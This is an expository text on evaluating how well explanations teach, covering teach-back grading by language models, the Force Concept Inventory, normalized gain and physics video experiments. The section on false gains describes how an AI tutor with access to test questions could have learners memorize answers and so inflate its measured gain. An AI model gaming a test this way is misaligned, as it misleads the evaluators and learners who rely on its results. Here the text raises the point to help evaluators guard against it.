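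The wording of the question matters too. In *Experiment Reconstruction Reduces Fixation on Surface Details of Explanations* (2019), Lau, Klemmer and colleagues had 72 students at the University of California, San Diego read about a psychology experiment which had found that people reason more easily about stereotypical animals than about rare ones. The students also read an explanation of the result, which included an irrelevant detail about brain cells. One group had to say why the experiment came out this way "based on the explanation above". The other group had to imagine being scientists who had repeated the experiment, and say why their own subjects might show the same result.

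Students in the first group often copied the text word for word, including the part about brain cells. Those in the second group mostly left that part out and proposed plausible mechanisms of their own, such as people feeling more confident about familiar birds. But they were less likely to mention the mechanism the text gave. A teach-back question that discourages copying can therefore elicit learners' own ideas rather than what they took from the explanation.

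Re-explaining the experiment didn't make students better judges of other explanations. Both groups later rated circular explanations that mentioned the brain higher than circular ones that didn't.

### A language model as the grader

Grading explanations by hand is slow, which is one reason teachers and researchers often prefer multiple choice. In *Practice Less, Explain More*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-5.1 to grade calculus explanations. The model gave each explanation 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1 point, depending on how complete and accurate the reasoning was.

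To check the model, two people graded 160 explanations from an earlier pilot study. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A score of 0 means graders agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 means they agree perfectly. The model agreed with each person about as well (0.68 and 0.66) as they agreed with each other (0.70). It scored 0.78 against the final human grades, for which the paper's first author had settled any disagreements.

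In the main experiment, 92 adults practised calculus for an hour. After each problem, one group chose an explanation from three options, and another wrote an explanation that the model graded. Anyone whose explanation fell short twice saw a sample answer. A control group only solved problems.

| Group | People | Problems completed | Pre-test | Post-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 29 | 58.9 | 75.2% | 84.6% |
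| Chose explanations | 35 | 43.8 | 75.4% | 81.3% |
| Wrote explanations | 28 | 16.9 | 76.0% | 85.2% |

The groups did not differ significantly on the post-test, although people who wrote explanations had completed less than a third as many problems as the control group. Everyone also answered transfer questions and explained their answers. Some of these questions left out a necessary fact, so the right answer was "not enough information". On these, people who had practised writing explanations scored 11.9 percentage points higher for their explanations than the control group (interval 1.2 to 22.6). They also chose the right option 9.3 points more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

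Chen and colleagues conclude that the practice improved people's ability to put their reasoning into words. But the model that graded the final explanations had also given this group, and only this group, an hour of feedback on how to improve their grades, so they may instead have learned what earns a high grade from that model. The check against human graders can't rule this out, because it used explanations from the pilot study. Having people grade the final explanations without knowing who wrote them would help settle the question.

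The paper's own illustration shows how such practice can go wrong. The question is why a function can be continuous but not differentiable at a point, and the first attempt is "Because it is what it is". The second mentions a sharp corner but leaves out why it matters. The model then supplies a reference answer, and the third attempt repeats that answer's opening sentence almost word for word.

### Grading by reconstruction

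Programming teachers often show students a short program and ask them to say in plain English what it does. To grade the answer, a language model can write a new program from the student's description alone. The student passes if the new program gives the same outputs as the original on a set of test inputs, so nobody has to judge the wording.

David Smith and Craig Zilles tested this method in *Code Generation Based Grading* (2024), using old exam answers from an introductory programming course. The method agreed moderately well with human graders. They disagreed mainly over students who described the code line by line, whom the method graded more leniently. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, such a student might write, "It stores the first number, then looks at each number in turn, and if that number is bigger it stores that one instead." A model can rebuild the program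 from this, but the student has only translated the code and may not have noticed what it is for.

A model can also rebuild the program correctly by supplying details the student doesn't know. If a student writes "it finds the median", the model can apply the usual rule of averaging the two middle values when a list has an even number of entries. The student may not know this rule, and may have guessed the whole answer from a variable called "med". A teacher can guard against this by changing the program to take the lower of the two middle values. For the list 1, 2, 3, 10, the changed program gives 2, while a program rebuilt from "it finds the median" gives 2.5, so the student passes only by describing what the program actually does.

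Reconstruction is harder to use outside programming. An evaluator could give a model a learner's explanation of the thrown ball and ask it to predict the ball's motion, but any modern model can do that without the explanation.

### Grading two answers about the ball

After the short passage about the thrown ball, the teach-back question asked why the ball slows down, stops and comes back. One learner writes:

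> Once the ball has left the hand, gravity is the only force on it. Gravity pulls it down with the same strength for the whole flight, and the ball slows because this pull acts against its motion.

Another writes:

> After she lets go, nothing is pushing it up. It keeps rising only because it was already moving. It's being pulled down all the time, so it loses speed until it has none left. It's still being pulled then, so it drops, faster and faster.

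A marking scheme might give one point for each of these ideas:

| Idea | In the passage? | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only gravity acts after release | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| The pull has the same strength throughout | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| The ball slows because the pull opposes its motion | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| The pull still acts at the top, so the ball doesn't stay there | No | 0 | 1 |
| The same pull speeds the ball up on the way down | No | 0 | 1 |
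| Total | | 3 | 4 |

If the scheme contained only the three ideas from the passage, the first learner would score 3 and the second would score 2. Yet the first answer nearly copies the passage and never explains why the ball comes back, while the second leaves out a detail but uses the idea to explain the whole flight. To reward understanding, the scheme has to include points that follow from the explanation but aren't stated in it.

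This protection disappears if the explainer supplies the missing sentence. Suppose the passage had ended, "The same pull stops the ball at the top and then makes it fall faster and faster." The first learner could copy that too and score 5 out of 5. A teacher or AI tutor who knows the marking scheme can end every lesson with a sentence for learners to repeat. So an evaluator needs to read the explanation alongside the answers and give little credit for phrases that appear in both. But some overlap is unavoidable, since there are few natural ways to say that gravity pulls things down.

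### Other sources of error

A grader may also read too much into a short answer. "Gravity slows it down and then brings it back" is true, but a learner who believes in a fading upward force could also write it. A grader who knows physics, whether a teacher or a language model, can easily supply the missing reasoning and give full marks. Requiring the grader to quote the learner's words for every point would make this less likely.

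Fluent writers have an advantage, and people writing in a second language may understand more than their answers show. This is a serious problem when the grade is used to make a decision about an individual. It matters less in a randomised comparison of two explainers, where both groups should have similar numbers of good writers. But random assignment doesn't remove the bias if one explainer gives learners better phrases to repeat.

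Random grading errors make real differences harder to see. If grades have a reliability of 0.70, about the level at which Chen's two human graders agreed, a true effect of d = 0.40 will appear as roughly

0.40 × √0.70 ≈ 0.33

and the evaluator will need about 1 / 0.70 ≈ 1.4 times as many learners to detect it. Systematic errors are worse, because testing more people doesn't remove them. A model that favours long answers will favour whichever explainer teaches learners to write at length, however many learners there are.

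### Follow-up questions, changed cases and delay

A follow-up question is the simplest way to check a suspiciously good answer. The evaluator might ask the first learner, "If gravity slows the ball, why does it speed up on the way down?" Someone who understands will say that the ball is now moving in the direction of the pull, while someone who has memorised the passage can only repeat the sentence about slowing. However, follow-ups can contain hints, and learners who get different questions are harder to compare. An evaluator can reduce both problems by writing the questions in advance and grading the first answer separately.

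The evaluator can also make the follow-up a small transfer question by changing the case. For example, what would happen if she threw the ball just as fast on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong? The ball would lose speed more slowly and rise about six times as high. Learners should have to give a reason, because many will have seen films of astronauts bouncing on the Moon and could guess that the ball goes higher.

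Finally, the evaluator can ask the learner to explain again a week later, without warning and without the text. People usually forget exact wording sooner than meaning, so a learner who memorised a sentence should have more trouble than one who can work the answer out again, as Pask wanted. A learner who answers poorly may have understood at the time and since forgotten, and comparing the answer with the graded first attempt helps with this. Some learners may also answer well because they looked it up. Comparing groups who heard different explanations helps with that problem, provided both groups were equally likely to look things up.

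## The Force Concept Inventory

Grading learners' own explanations takes judgment every time, but with a concept inventory, researchers make most of those judgments in advance, so anyone can mark the answers in seconds. The Force Concept Inventory (FCI) covers forces and motion. Its 1995 version has 30 questions with five options each.

### How wrong answers became options

The FCI grew out of an earlier test from Arizona State University. *The initial knowledge state of college physics students* (Halloun and Hestenes, 1985) describes testing versions of it over three years with more than 1,000 introductory college physics students. Students wrote their own answers in the early versions, and the researchers then turned the answers that reflected the most common misconceptions into the wrong options of a multiple-choice test.

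Halloun and Hestenes also checked that the questions were clear. Eleven graduate students agreed on the right answer to every question, and interviews with 22 introductory students showed that they understood the questions and the answer options. The two researchers searched the answers of 31 A students for mistakes that bad wording could have caused, and found none. In interviews, students nearly always repeated the answers they had given on paper, and could usually give reasons for them.

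The test's reliability, on a scale similar to Cronbach's alpha, was 0.86 before the course and 0.89 after it. Taking the pre-test didn't seem to help students on the post-test, since 29 students who had missed the pre-test did about as well as their classmates.

In *Force Concept Inventory*, Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992) kept about half of these questions and added new ones. They also listed 28 misconceptions and the wrong options that suggest each of them. After interviewing 16 physics graduate students, they dropped two questions that people misread more than half the time. Ten of the 16 students, including five of the eight Americans, had trouble understanding the English text, mostly because they overlooked small words such as prepositions.

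### Stating Newton's third law and using it

Under Newton's third law, when one object pushes on another, the second pushes back equally hard in the opposite direction. Hestenes reported in 1998 that nearly 80% of students could state the law at the start of an introductory college course, but fewer than 15% fully understood it at the end.

Physics teachers try to keep the real FCI questions out of circulation. This one is new, but in the same style:

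> A heavy bowling ball rolls into a pin that is standing still. While they are touching,
>
> (a) the ball pushes on the pin harder than the pin pushes on the ball, because the ball is heavier.
> (b) the ball pushes on the pin harder than the pin pushes on the ball, because the ball was moving.
> (c) the ball pushes on the pin, but the pin is only in the way and doesn't push back.
> (d) the ball and the pin push on each other equally hard.
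> (e) neither pushes on the other; the ball just passes some of its motion to the pin.

The right answer is (d). A student can recite the law and still choose (a), because the pin flies away while the ball hardly slows down. Hestenes and colleagues think that students picture a collision as a contest in which the stronger side exerts the larger force. The forces are equal, but the same force changes a lighter object's speed more. If the ball weighs 6 kilograms and the pin 1.5, the pin's speed changes four times as much as the ball's.

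Three of the 16 graduate students also got the third law wrong. Hestenes led them to see that if one object in a pair pushed harder than the other, the pair could speed up with nothing outside pushing it. All three then corrected their mistakes.

Hestenes and colleagues report that most physics professors at first thought the FCI too trivial to be informative, and were shocked when their own students did badly. A retention question asking students to state the law would have hidden the problem.

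### Normalized gain

Suppose a class scores 40% on the FCI before a course and 64% after it. The rise of 24 points is hard to compare with that of a class that started at 80% and could gain only 20. Normalized gain allows for this by dividing the rise by the room for improvement:

g = (post − pre) / (100 − pre) = (64 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 24 / 60 = 0.4

The formula comes from a simple model of learning. Before the course, the class gets (100 − pre) percent of the answers wrong. If teaching corrects a fraction g of these and doesn't spoil any right answers, then

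post = pre + g × (100 − pre)

and solving for g gives the normalized gain. A gain of 0.4 means that the class closed 40% of the gap between its starting score and a perfect one.

These are some of the results that Hestenes and colleagues published with the test, with the gains calculated from them:

| Course | Had the teacher seen the test? | Before | After | Rise | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
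| Regular courses at Arizona high schools | No | 27% | 48% | 21 points | 0.29 |
| Regular course at Arizona State University | No | 52% | 63% | 11 points | 0.23 |
| Van Heuvelen's course for less prepared university students | No | 34% | 63% | 29 points | 0.44 |
| Wells's regular high school class | Yes | 28% | 64% | 36 points | 0.50 |
| Wells's honors high school class | Yes | 42% | 78% | 36 points | 0.62 |

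Scores in both of Wells's classes rose by 36 points, but the honors class had the higher gain because it had less room to improve. Wells had helped write the test, so his results should be treated with more caution than the others. Hestenes and colleagues say he was careful not to teach to it. Van Heuvelen, who hadn't seen the test, used similar methods and also got a much larger gain than the conventional courses.

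A normalized gain is different from an effect size. The Arizona high schools' gain of 0.29 looks modest even though their scores rose by about 1.5 standard deviations. That second figure comes from testing the same pupils before and after months of lessons, so it isn't comparable to an effect size from a trial with a control group.

### Hake's survey of 62 courses

Normalized gain became popular through *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods* (Hake, 1998), a survey of 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students at high schools, colleges and universities. The survey used scores on the FCI and its forerunner. In the 14 traditional courses, students mainly listened to lectures, followed set instructions in the lab and solved standard problems. The other 48 made substantial use of interactive teaching, in which students work on ideas and get immediate feedback from classmates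 or teachers.

The average gain was 0.23 in the traditional courses and 0.48 in the interactive ones. A class that started at 40% would finish at about 54% with average traditional teaching and 69% with average interactive teaching. All 14 traditional courses and seven of the interactive ones had gains below 0.3, and no course reached 0.7.

Hake asked teachers to send in their results, and he acknowledges that people with good results are more likely to do so, so the survey can't show how well interactive teaching works in a typical classroom. Still, some interactive courses achieved much more than any traditional course in the sample. Within the same institution, interactive courses were still ahead of traditional ones by 0.23 to 0.33.

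The teachers who adopted new methods may also have been more enthusiastic or more skilled, because nobody assigned courses to methods at random. The Harvard lecture experiment did use random assignment, and its students also learned more when they tried problems before seeing the solutions.

### Why the gain can depend on the starting score

In Hake's survey, a course's normalized gain was almost unrelated to its pre-test score (a correlation of +0.02), but courses that started higher tended to have smaller rises in raw points (−0.49) and higher final scores (+0.55). This is a good argument for using normalized gain to compare courses, though the formula does not guarantee that the correlation with pre-test scores will be this weak in other data.

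The formula assumes that students never lose a right answer. Suppose that equally good teaching in two classes corrects 40% of wrong answers but also turns 5% of right answers into wrong ones. The class that starts at 40% gains 24 points and loses 2, for a normalized gain of 22/60 = 0.37. The class that starts at 80% gains 8 points and loses 4, for a normalized gain of only 4/20 = 0.20.

Classes with different starting scores also have different ideas left to learn. Hestenes and colleagues found that misconceptions about the third law are among the last that students overcome, so a class that starts with a high score may have mostly difficult ideas left. But its students may also learn faster because they already know more.

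Random guessing doesn't change the gain if students always have a one in five chance on questions they can't answer, because it shrinks the rise in score and the room for improvement in the same proportion. But Hake points out that beginners may score below 20% because they find the distractors so attractive. If a class starts at 10%, gives up its misconceptions and then guesses, it will score about 20% and have a gain of 0.11 without having learned any of the right answers.

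Individual gains can be very unstable. A learner who gets 27 of 30 questions right and then 28 has a gain of 0.33, while one who goes from 9 to 10 has a gain of 0.05. An evaluator comparing two explainers should assign learners to them at random and report the raw scores as well.

### What the score measures

Hestenes and colleagues divide the Newtonian idea of force into six parts, such as the third law and the way several forces combine. Huffman and Heller (1995), in *What does the force concept inventory actually measure?*, tested whether students' knowledge has the same six parts. They used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that the same people tend to get right. Six parts should have produced six groups, but among 145 high school students the analysis found only two. Huffman and Heller concluded that the questions were "only loosely related to each other" and that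 instructors shouldn't be too sure the FCI measures understanding of a "force concept".

Hestenes and Halloun (1995), in *Interpreting the Force Concept Inventory*, replied that the six parts describe physics and were not meant to describe students' beliefs. Most of the students tested did not yet think in Newton's terms, so their answers didn't form a coherent pattern. The total score can still measure how far a student is from the Newtonian view. They suggest that students begin to use Newtonian ideas coherently at a score of about 60% and have mastered them at about 85%.

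Heller and Huffman then looked at 103 university students who had scored above 85%, and found only weak correlations between questions even in this group. In *The search for conceptual coherence in FCI data*, Halloun and Hestenes objected that correlation is the wrong measure when nearly everyone answers correctly. If 500 students answer two questions, and one student misses both while everyone else gets both right, the correlation is 1. If instead one student misses only the first question and another misses only the second, the correlation is about −0.002, although the group knows almost exactly as much as before.

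This objection is sound, but it also undermines Hestenes and Halloun's guarantee, made a year earlier, that physics professors' answers would correlate almost perfectly. If every professor got every question right, there would be no correlation to calculate.

Later evidence supports parts of both positions. In one set of students' answers, a single common factor explained 18% of the variation before instruction and 31% after it, as one would expect if teaching made students' ideas more coherent. Factor analyses have found as many as five factors, but the factors differ a lot between studies. *Confirmatory factor analysis applied to the force concept inventory* (2018) reports that nobody had checked the proposed groupings on independent data, and set out to do so. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026) examines whether such groupings hold in different countries.

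Another weakness is that students can choose the right answer for the wrong reason. Hestenes and colleagues noticed that students could justify the right answer to one question with the mistaken idea that the stronger force always wins. They interviewed 20 high school students and found that right answers for wrong reasons were "fairly common", so they advise treating any score below about 80% as an upper limit on what the student understands. Hake cites the same article but calls such answers relatively rare.

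An evaluator can use the total score to compare groups, but should be careful with scores for a single idea. A student who guesses randomly on four questions about Newton's third law has an 18% chance of getting at least two right.

### What it would take to grade AI explanations

The FCI suits a whole course in mechanics. A chatbot's explanation often covers one idea in a few minutes, so an evaluator would need several good questions on that idea, and similar sets for every other subject. (Researchers have tested short physics videos with FCI questions, which a later section describes.)

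Each new inventory takes a lot of work. The Classical Relativity Concept Inventory has only 21 questions, about how motion looks from places such as a moving boat. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* that its developers used interviews, expert review, pilot studies and statistical checks. They collected answers from 267 first-year students at the University of Trento over several years.

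Evaluators also need parallel forms, which are different sets of questions of equal difficulty on the same ideas. Someone who reads a ten-minute explanation between two tests will remember the questions, whereas students who took the earlier test at the start and end of a course had months to forget them. PER-Central, a catalogue of physics education research, lists one study that divided the FCI into two equivalent half-length tests and another that checked those half-length tests by experiment.

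Even a small difference in difficulty between the forms affects the measured gain. If the second form is 5 points easier, a class that scores 40% on the first will score 45% on the second without learning anything, a gain of 0.08. If half of the learners take the forms in the opposite order, this error cancels out on average.

AI can help translate the FCI. In *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI*, Babayeva, Dunlap and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o translate the test into 53 languages and back into English. The model then answered the translated questions, as a rough check on whether they still made sense. It got 75% right on average, compared with 77% in the original English.

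The model also made translation mistakes that a teacher would have to catch. It changed the physical meaning of some questions, and 30 questions were missing content when it translated them back. Babayeva and colleagues conclude that only a physicist who knows both languages can fully validate a translation. A model may also correctly answer a badly translated question that would confuse a pupil.

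AI test-takers can sometimes reveal a wording problem. One question in the English version of the relativity inventory used the word "comoving", which has a special meaning in some areas of physics. GPT-5.2 answered the question correctly 3% of the time, although 87% of the Italian students had answered the original correctly. When Tufino and colleagues changed the word to "attached", the model was right 80% of the time.

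AI models are less useful for choosing distractors. When the models in this study made mistakes, they usually repeated the same wrong option, which was often not the one students chose most. Students' errors were also more spread out. A language model can suggest plausible distractors quickly, but researchers still have to find out which ones attract students.

### AI models that know the questions

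A 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 77% on the English FCI, and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from the same period, scored 84%. Both models correctly answered all 19 questions that don't require a picture every time. On the 11 that do, GPT-4o was right about 38% of the time and o1 about 56%.

The models may have seen the FCI in their training data, since its questions and answers have been online for decades. Tufino and colleagues avoided this problem by using the relativity inventory before it was publicly available. In December 2025 and January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash got 97% right, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73% (about 85% with its reasoning mode on). The students got 62%. Most of the models' errors came from misreading pictures. Stronger models have appeared since. So AI models can do very well on conceptual questions they haven't memorized.

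A model's exposure to the FCI questions can make the test a poor measure of its explanations, even if the model can explain the physics correctly. Suppose a learner asks why a bowling ball and a pin push on each other equally hard, and the model illustrates its answer with a collision from the FCI. The learner may then recognize the collision on the test and remember the answer, so the question measures retention when the evaluator believes it measures transfer. This can happen even if nobody has trained the model to raise test scores.

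An evaluator can check whether a model knows a test. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) describes doing this with published psychological questionnaires. The model gets the name of a questionnaire and the number of a question, and has to reproduce the question's text or its key word. The success rate is the share of key words it gets right. GPT-4o could also tell which personality test a statement came from and that it measured extraversion. On the FCI, a high success rate would be good evidence that a model knows the test, but a low one wouldn't rule it out, because the model might recognize questions it can't recite.

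Learners can cheat too, by asking a chatbot for the answers. Tufino and colleagues therefore recommend giving concept inventories in person under supervision.

### How an explainer can produce a false gain

An explainer with access to the questions can also teach the expected answers directly. Suppose a learner gets 12 of the FCI's 30 questions right, or 40%. If a tutor has the learner memorize the answers to nine of the other 18, the learner will score 21 out of 30, or 70%. That is a gain of 30 percentage points out of a possible 60, so the normalized gain is 0.5, slightly above the average for interactive courses in Hake's survey, although the learner may have understood nothing new. Training an AI tutor to increase normalized gain would reward this kind of teaching.

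Hestenes and colleagues warned in 1992 that students can memorize FCI answers "as well as anything else", and they doubted the highest scores from Arizona honors classes in their own data. They say one sign of leaked answers is an odd pattern of responses, especially if everyone in a class picks the same wrong option. This would expose a tutor only if some of the answers it taught were wrong.

At Indiana University, Hake and other instructors called the FCI a "diagnostic mechanics exam" so that students wouldn't look it up. They also collected every copy and never posted the answers. Hake didn't think leaks explained the results of his survey, since even the best course gained only 0.69 on very basic questions. But some universities were already giving out answers, and he feared the test might be useful for only another year. He suggested drawing questions from a large pool, so that instructors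 wouldn't know which ones their students would get. For grading AI explanations, the pool would also have to stay out of the AI's training data.

A later test may reveal some false gains. Halloun and Hestenes report that memorized answers raise FCI scores only briefly, probably because the old beliefs are so convincing that they soon return. But an explainer can teach a simple rule that is easier to remember, such as "whenever two things push, the pushes are equal", which gives the right answer to the bowling question and other questions about the third law.

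An evaluator could catch a misreading of Newton's third law with a question about two people pushing on opposite sides of a crate that speeds up to the left. A learner who thinks opposing forces are always equal will say that the two people push equally hard, but the person pushing left must be pushing harder. The third law is about the forces between two objects, such as a person and the crate, while here both people's forces act on the crate.

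## Misconception probes and the physics video experiments

Researchers write the wrong answers on a concept inventory to reveal specific misconceptions, but a total score doesn't show which wrong answers a learner chose. Misconception probes use that information. Evaluators need these probes because, in experiments with short physics videos, some students kept their old ideas after a clear and correct explanation, and others felt they had understood a false one.

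### Four videos about the same physics

In *Saying the wrong thing* (2008), Muller, Bewes and colleagues randomly assigned first-year physics students at the University of Sydney to one of four online videos about Newton's first and second laws. All four presented the same correct physics with the same examples, such as a juggling ball in flight.

- The exposition was a concise lecture.
- The extended exposition added interesting material that the test didn't cover.
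- The refutation added common misconceptions to the lecture, and the speaker explained why each was wrong.
- In the dialogue, a student voiced the same misconceptions and a tutor questioned them.

In the refutation, for example, the speaker described the belief in a fading upward force, then said that no such force exists and that people who believe in it are confusing force with velocity. In the dialogue, the student said that this force and gravity balance at the top, and the tutor asked why, if so, the ball didn't keep doing what it was doing.

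Students answered the same 26 multiple-choice questions before and after the video. Most came from the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation. Every video stated the answers to 12 of the questions, and the other 14 required students to apply what they had heard. Of the 678 participants, 364 remained after the researchers excluded those who didn't finish, watched more than one video, rushed the test or had scored over 95% at the start.

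| Video | Length (min:sec) | Students | Mean gain (out of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposition | 7:02 | 91 | 1.77 |
| Extended exposition | 11:22 | 95 | 2.41 |
| Refutation | 9:33 | 86 | 4.41 |
| Dialogue | 11:22 | 92 | 4.77 |

The exposition group gained fewer than two marks, although the video had just given them the answers to 12 questions. Their median score beforehand was 8, so a typical student still had at least four of those answers to learn. Extra viewing time doesn't explain the dialogue's success, because the extended exposition was just as long.

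Muller and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.79 for the refutation and 0.83 for the dialogue, relative to the exposition. These figures are large partly because the researchers divided by the standard deviation of students' gains rather than of their scores. Median final scores ranged from 23% in the beginners' course to 85% in the advanced one, so the standard deviation of scores was probably at least 6 marks. The dialogue's 3-mark lead would then be at most about half a standard deviation, which is still a large effect for an 11-minute video.

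Beginners and students in the regular course clearly learned more from the two videos with misconceptions. Advanced students showed a similar but unreliable pattern, perhaps because they had little room to improve.

The test may have favoured the refutation and dialogue videos. Both named wrong ideas that physics education researchers had documented, and the test's distractors draw on the same research. Some students may have learned to avoid an option about a fading force without being able to say what does happen. Separate results for the 14 application questions would have helped to check this, but the paper doesn't give them. Students also took the test straight after the video, so the experiment didn't measure how long the gains lasted.

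### Clear videos and confusing ones

Muller and Sharma (2007), in *Tackling misconceptions in introductory physics using multimedia presentations*, report that students' confidence in their test answers rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points on a seven-point scale after each of the four videos, so it did not reflect these differences in learning.

Students Muller interviewed called the exposition "clear", "concise" and "easy to understand", and the dialogue "confusing", according to THE Journal's *Helll-ooo! Watching Videos Does Not Necessarily Lead to Learning*. An evaluator who asked only about clarity would have picked the less effective video, much as the Harvard students preferred the smoother lecture.

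Some students hardly noticed that the exposition contradicted them. In a later YouTube video, transcribed by VoiceTube, Muller quotes one who found the exposition easy to follow because "I knew already what she was talking about". Another remembered hearing that the ball was "slowly decreasing in force", which is the misconception rather than what was in the exposition. Muller and Sharma think misconceptions make students feel that they already know the material, so they pay less attention, and also interfere with their memory of what they have just heard.

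The dialogue made this harder to miss because students heard their own idea and then what was wrong with it. Muller, Sharma and Reimann (2008), in *Raising cognitive load with linear multimedia to promote conceptual change*, found in interviews that students seemed to work more actively at understanding when a video raised such misconceptions. Those who watched the dialogue also saw themselves as similar to the student in it.

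### A video that taught the wrong physics

Popular videos sometimes present a misconception as fact. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (Kulgemeyer and Wittwer, 2022) describes a German YouTube video that introduces force with the sentence "If someone is powerful, he has got a lot of force". By June 2021, the video had nearly 600,000 views, 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes.

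To find out what such a video does to beginners, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer made two of their own, each a little over two minutes long, with the same narrator, pictures and style. One correctly explained that a force changes an object's motion. The other taught that a moving object needs a force to keep it going and that objects can store force. The researchers randomly assigned 149 trainee primary school teachers, most of whom knew little physics, to one of the videos. (They told the misled group the truth afterwards.)

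Each of the nine test questions had two correct options and two that would be correct if the misconceptions were true. The researchers gave every learner one score for correct ideas and another for misconceptions. After they adjusted for what learners had believed beforehand, the video watched accounted for 48% of the variation in misconception scores and 21% of the variation in scores for correct ideas. Learners who watched the misleading video had more misconceptions and fewer correct ideas.

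Students who watched the misleading video were about as sure as those who watched the correct one that the video was correct and well explained, that they had understood it, and that they needed no more teaching on the topic. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected the misleading video to be more convincing because it fits everyday experience, but they found no evidence for this. The experiment was large enough to make a difference of more than about 0.4 standard deviations unlikely, but it could have missed a smaller one.

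A test that recorded only right and wrong answers would have shown that the misleading video taught less correct physics, but not that it taught something false. A learner who ticks no options and one who ticks both wrong options each score zero for correct ideas, but only the second has a misconception. The difference affects what a teacher should do next. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer worry that people who believe they have understood will see later lessons as irrelevant, though they didn't test this.

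The same problem arises with whole classes. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) points out that right-or-wrong scoring does not distinguish a shared misconception from scattered guessing. Suppose 24 of 40 pupils get a four-option question wrong in each of two classes. In one class, 20 of the 24 choose the option about a fading force, while in the other, eight pupils choose each wrong option. Both classes score 40%, but only the first class's answers show an obvious misconception for the teacher to discuss.

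The learners in this experiment may have trusted the video partly because a university had shown it to them. The questions also stayed close to the content of the videos, so the results show what people took from them but not how far they would apply it.

### Whether a task after the video helps

Applying what a video taught might correct people's overestimates of how much they learned from it. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, tested this in two experiments with similar trainee teachers. Everyone watched a correct seven-and-a-half-minute video about four properties of energy, for example that energy can change form but the total stays the same. Some then spent up to half an hour applying these properties to new examples, such as a car driving uphill. The control group only watched the video.

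In the first experiment, the two groups initially rated their understanding almost equally, at 3.60 and 3.59 on a five-point scale. After the task, the first group's rating fell to 3.30. Their test scores were no better than the control group's (49% against 50%), so the task had made them less confident without teaching them any more. Muller's refutation, by contrast, taught students more than the other videos did, but didn't raise their confidence any more.

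Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer conclude that the task made people's views of themselves more realistic, and average scores of about 50% do suggest that people had reason to rate themselves lower. But the ratings before and after the task don't measure quite the same thing. For the second rating, the researchers dropped or reworded some questions about the video, so that one asked whether the task, instead of the video, had been easy to understand. Someone who found the task hard could therefore give a lower rating without changing their mind about how well they understood energy.

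The correlation between people's knowledge and their belief in their understanding was 0.36 in the task group and 0.21 in the control group. With 88 and 96 people, a gap this size could easily be due to chance, so it is only weak evidence that the task group had better self-knowledge.

The second experiment added a simpler task, in which people restated the four properties and explained them with the video's own examples. People's belief in their own understanding fell from 3.70 to 3.53 after this task and from 3.57 to 3.21 after the harder one. The groups had only 36 and 30 people, but the difference between the two tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. A task that goes beyond the video seems to lower confidence more than one that repeats it.

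The results a month later are hard to interpret. Only 36 people from the two groups in the first experiment and 48 from the three groups in the second took the final test. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer argue that the tasks had a lasting benefit, because in the second experiment belief and knowledge were correlated among those who had done a task (0.50) but not in the control group (0.03). Yet the control group had become the least confident of the three (2.49, against 2.92 and 3.10), and one would expect higher confidence if its members still had an illusion of understanding.

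The control group had also started with less knowledge, scoring 29% on the pre-test compared with 41% and 44% for the other two groups. The paper's discussion mistakenly says that the control group knew more. There is therefore fairly good evidence that tasks reduce confidence straight away, but it is not yet clear that they make people better at judging what they know, either immediately or a month later.

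### Asking for a reason and a confidence rating

A rating of the whole topic can't identify a learner's specific misconceptions, so physics educators use multi-tier questions, which ask about the reasoning behind each answer. *Addressing misconceptions in university physics* (2024) describes the common formats. A two-tier question asks for an answer and a reason, and a three-tier question also asks how confident the learner is. A four-tier question asks for separate confidence ratings for the answer and the reason.

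Here is a three-tier question about the idea that objects store force:

> A capsule drifts through empty space, far from any star or planet, with its engine off. What happens to its speed?
>
> (a) It stays the same. (b) It gradually falls. (c) It gradually rises.
>
> Why?
>
> (i) No force acts on it, so its motion doesn't change.
> (ii) It still has the force that the engine gave it.
> (iii) An object needs air around it to keep its speed.
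>
> How sure are you, from 0 to 100%?

The correct choices are (a) and (i). A learner who picks (a) and (ii) has reached the right answer through the misconception that the capsule keeps going because nothing in space can use up its stored force. This learner would get full marks on an ordinary multiple-choice question.

The extra tier also reduces lucky guesses. Someone guessing at random gets the answer right one time in three, but gets both the answer and the reason right only one time in nine.

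An evaluator can interpret the combinations roughly like this:

| Answer | Reason | Confidence | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | High | Knowledge |
| Right | Right | Low | Knowledge the learner doubts, or a lucky guess |
| Right | Wrong | High | Misconception that happens to give the right answer |
| Right | Wrong | Low | Lucky guess |
| Wrong | Right | High or low | Slip, misreading or partial knowledge |
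| Wrong | Wrong | High | Confidently held misconception |
| Wrong | Wrong | Low | Lack of knowledge |

Suppose that two learners, Ruth and Colin, answer five questions of this kind.

| Question | Ruth | Colin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right answer, right reason, 90% sure | Right answer, stored force, 90% sure |
| 2 | Right answer, right reason, 90% sure | Right answer, unrelated reason, 30% sure |
| 3 | Wrong answer, unrelated reason, 30% sure | Wrong answer, stored force, 90% sure |
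| 4 | Wrong answer, unrelated reason, 20% sure | Wrong answer, stored force, 90% sure |
| 5 | Wrong answer, unrelated reason, 20% sure | Wrong answer, stored force, 90% sure |

Ruth and Colin each get two answers out of five right. If a question counts only when the reason is right too, Ruth still has two and Colin has none. Ruth knows part of the topic and is unsure of the rest. Colin makes one lucky guess and uses the same wrong idea on the other four questions, where it leads him to the right answer once.

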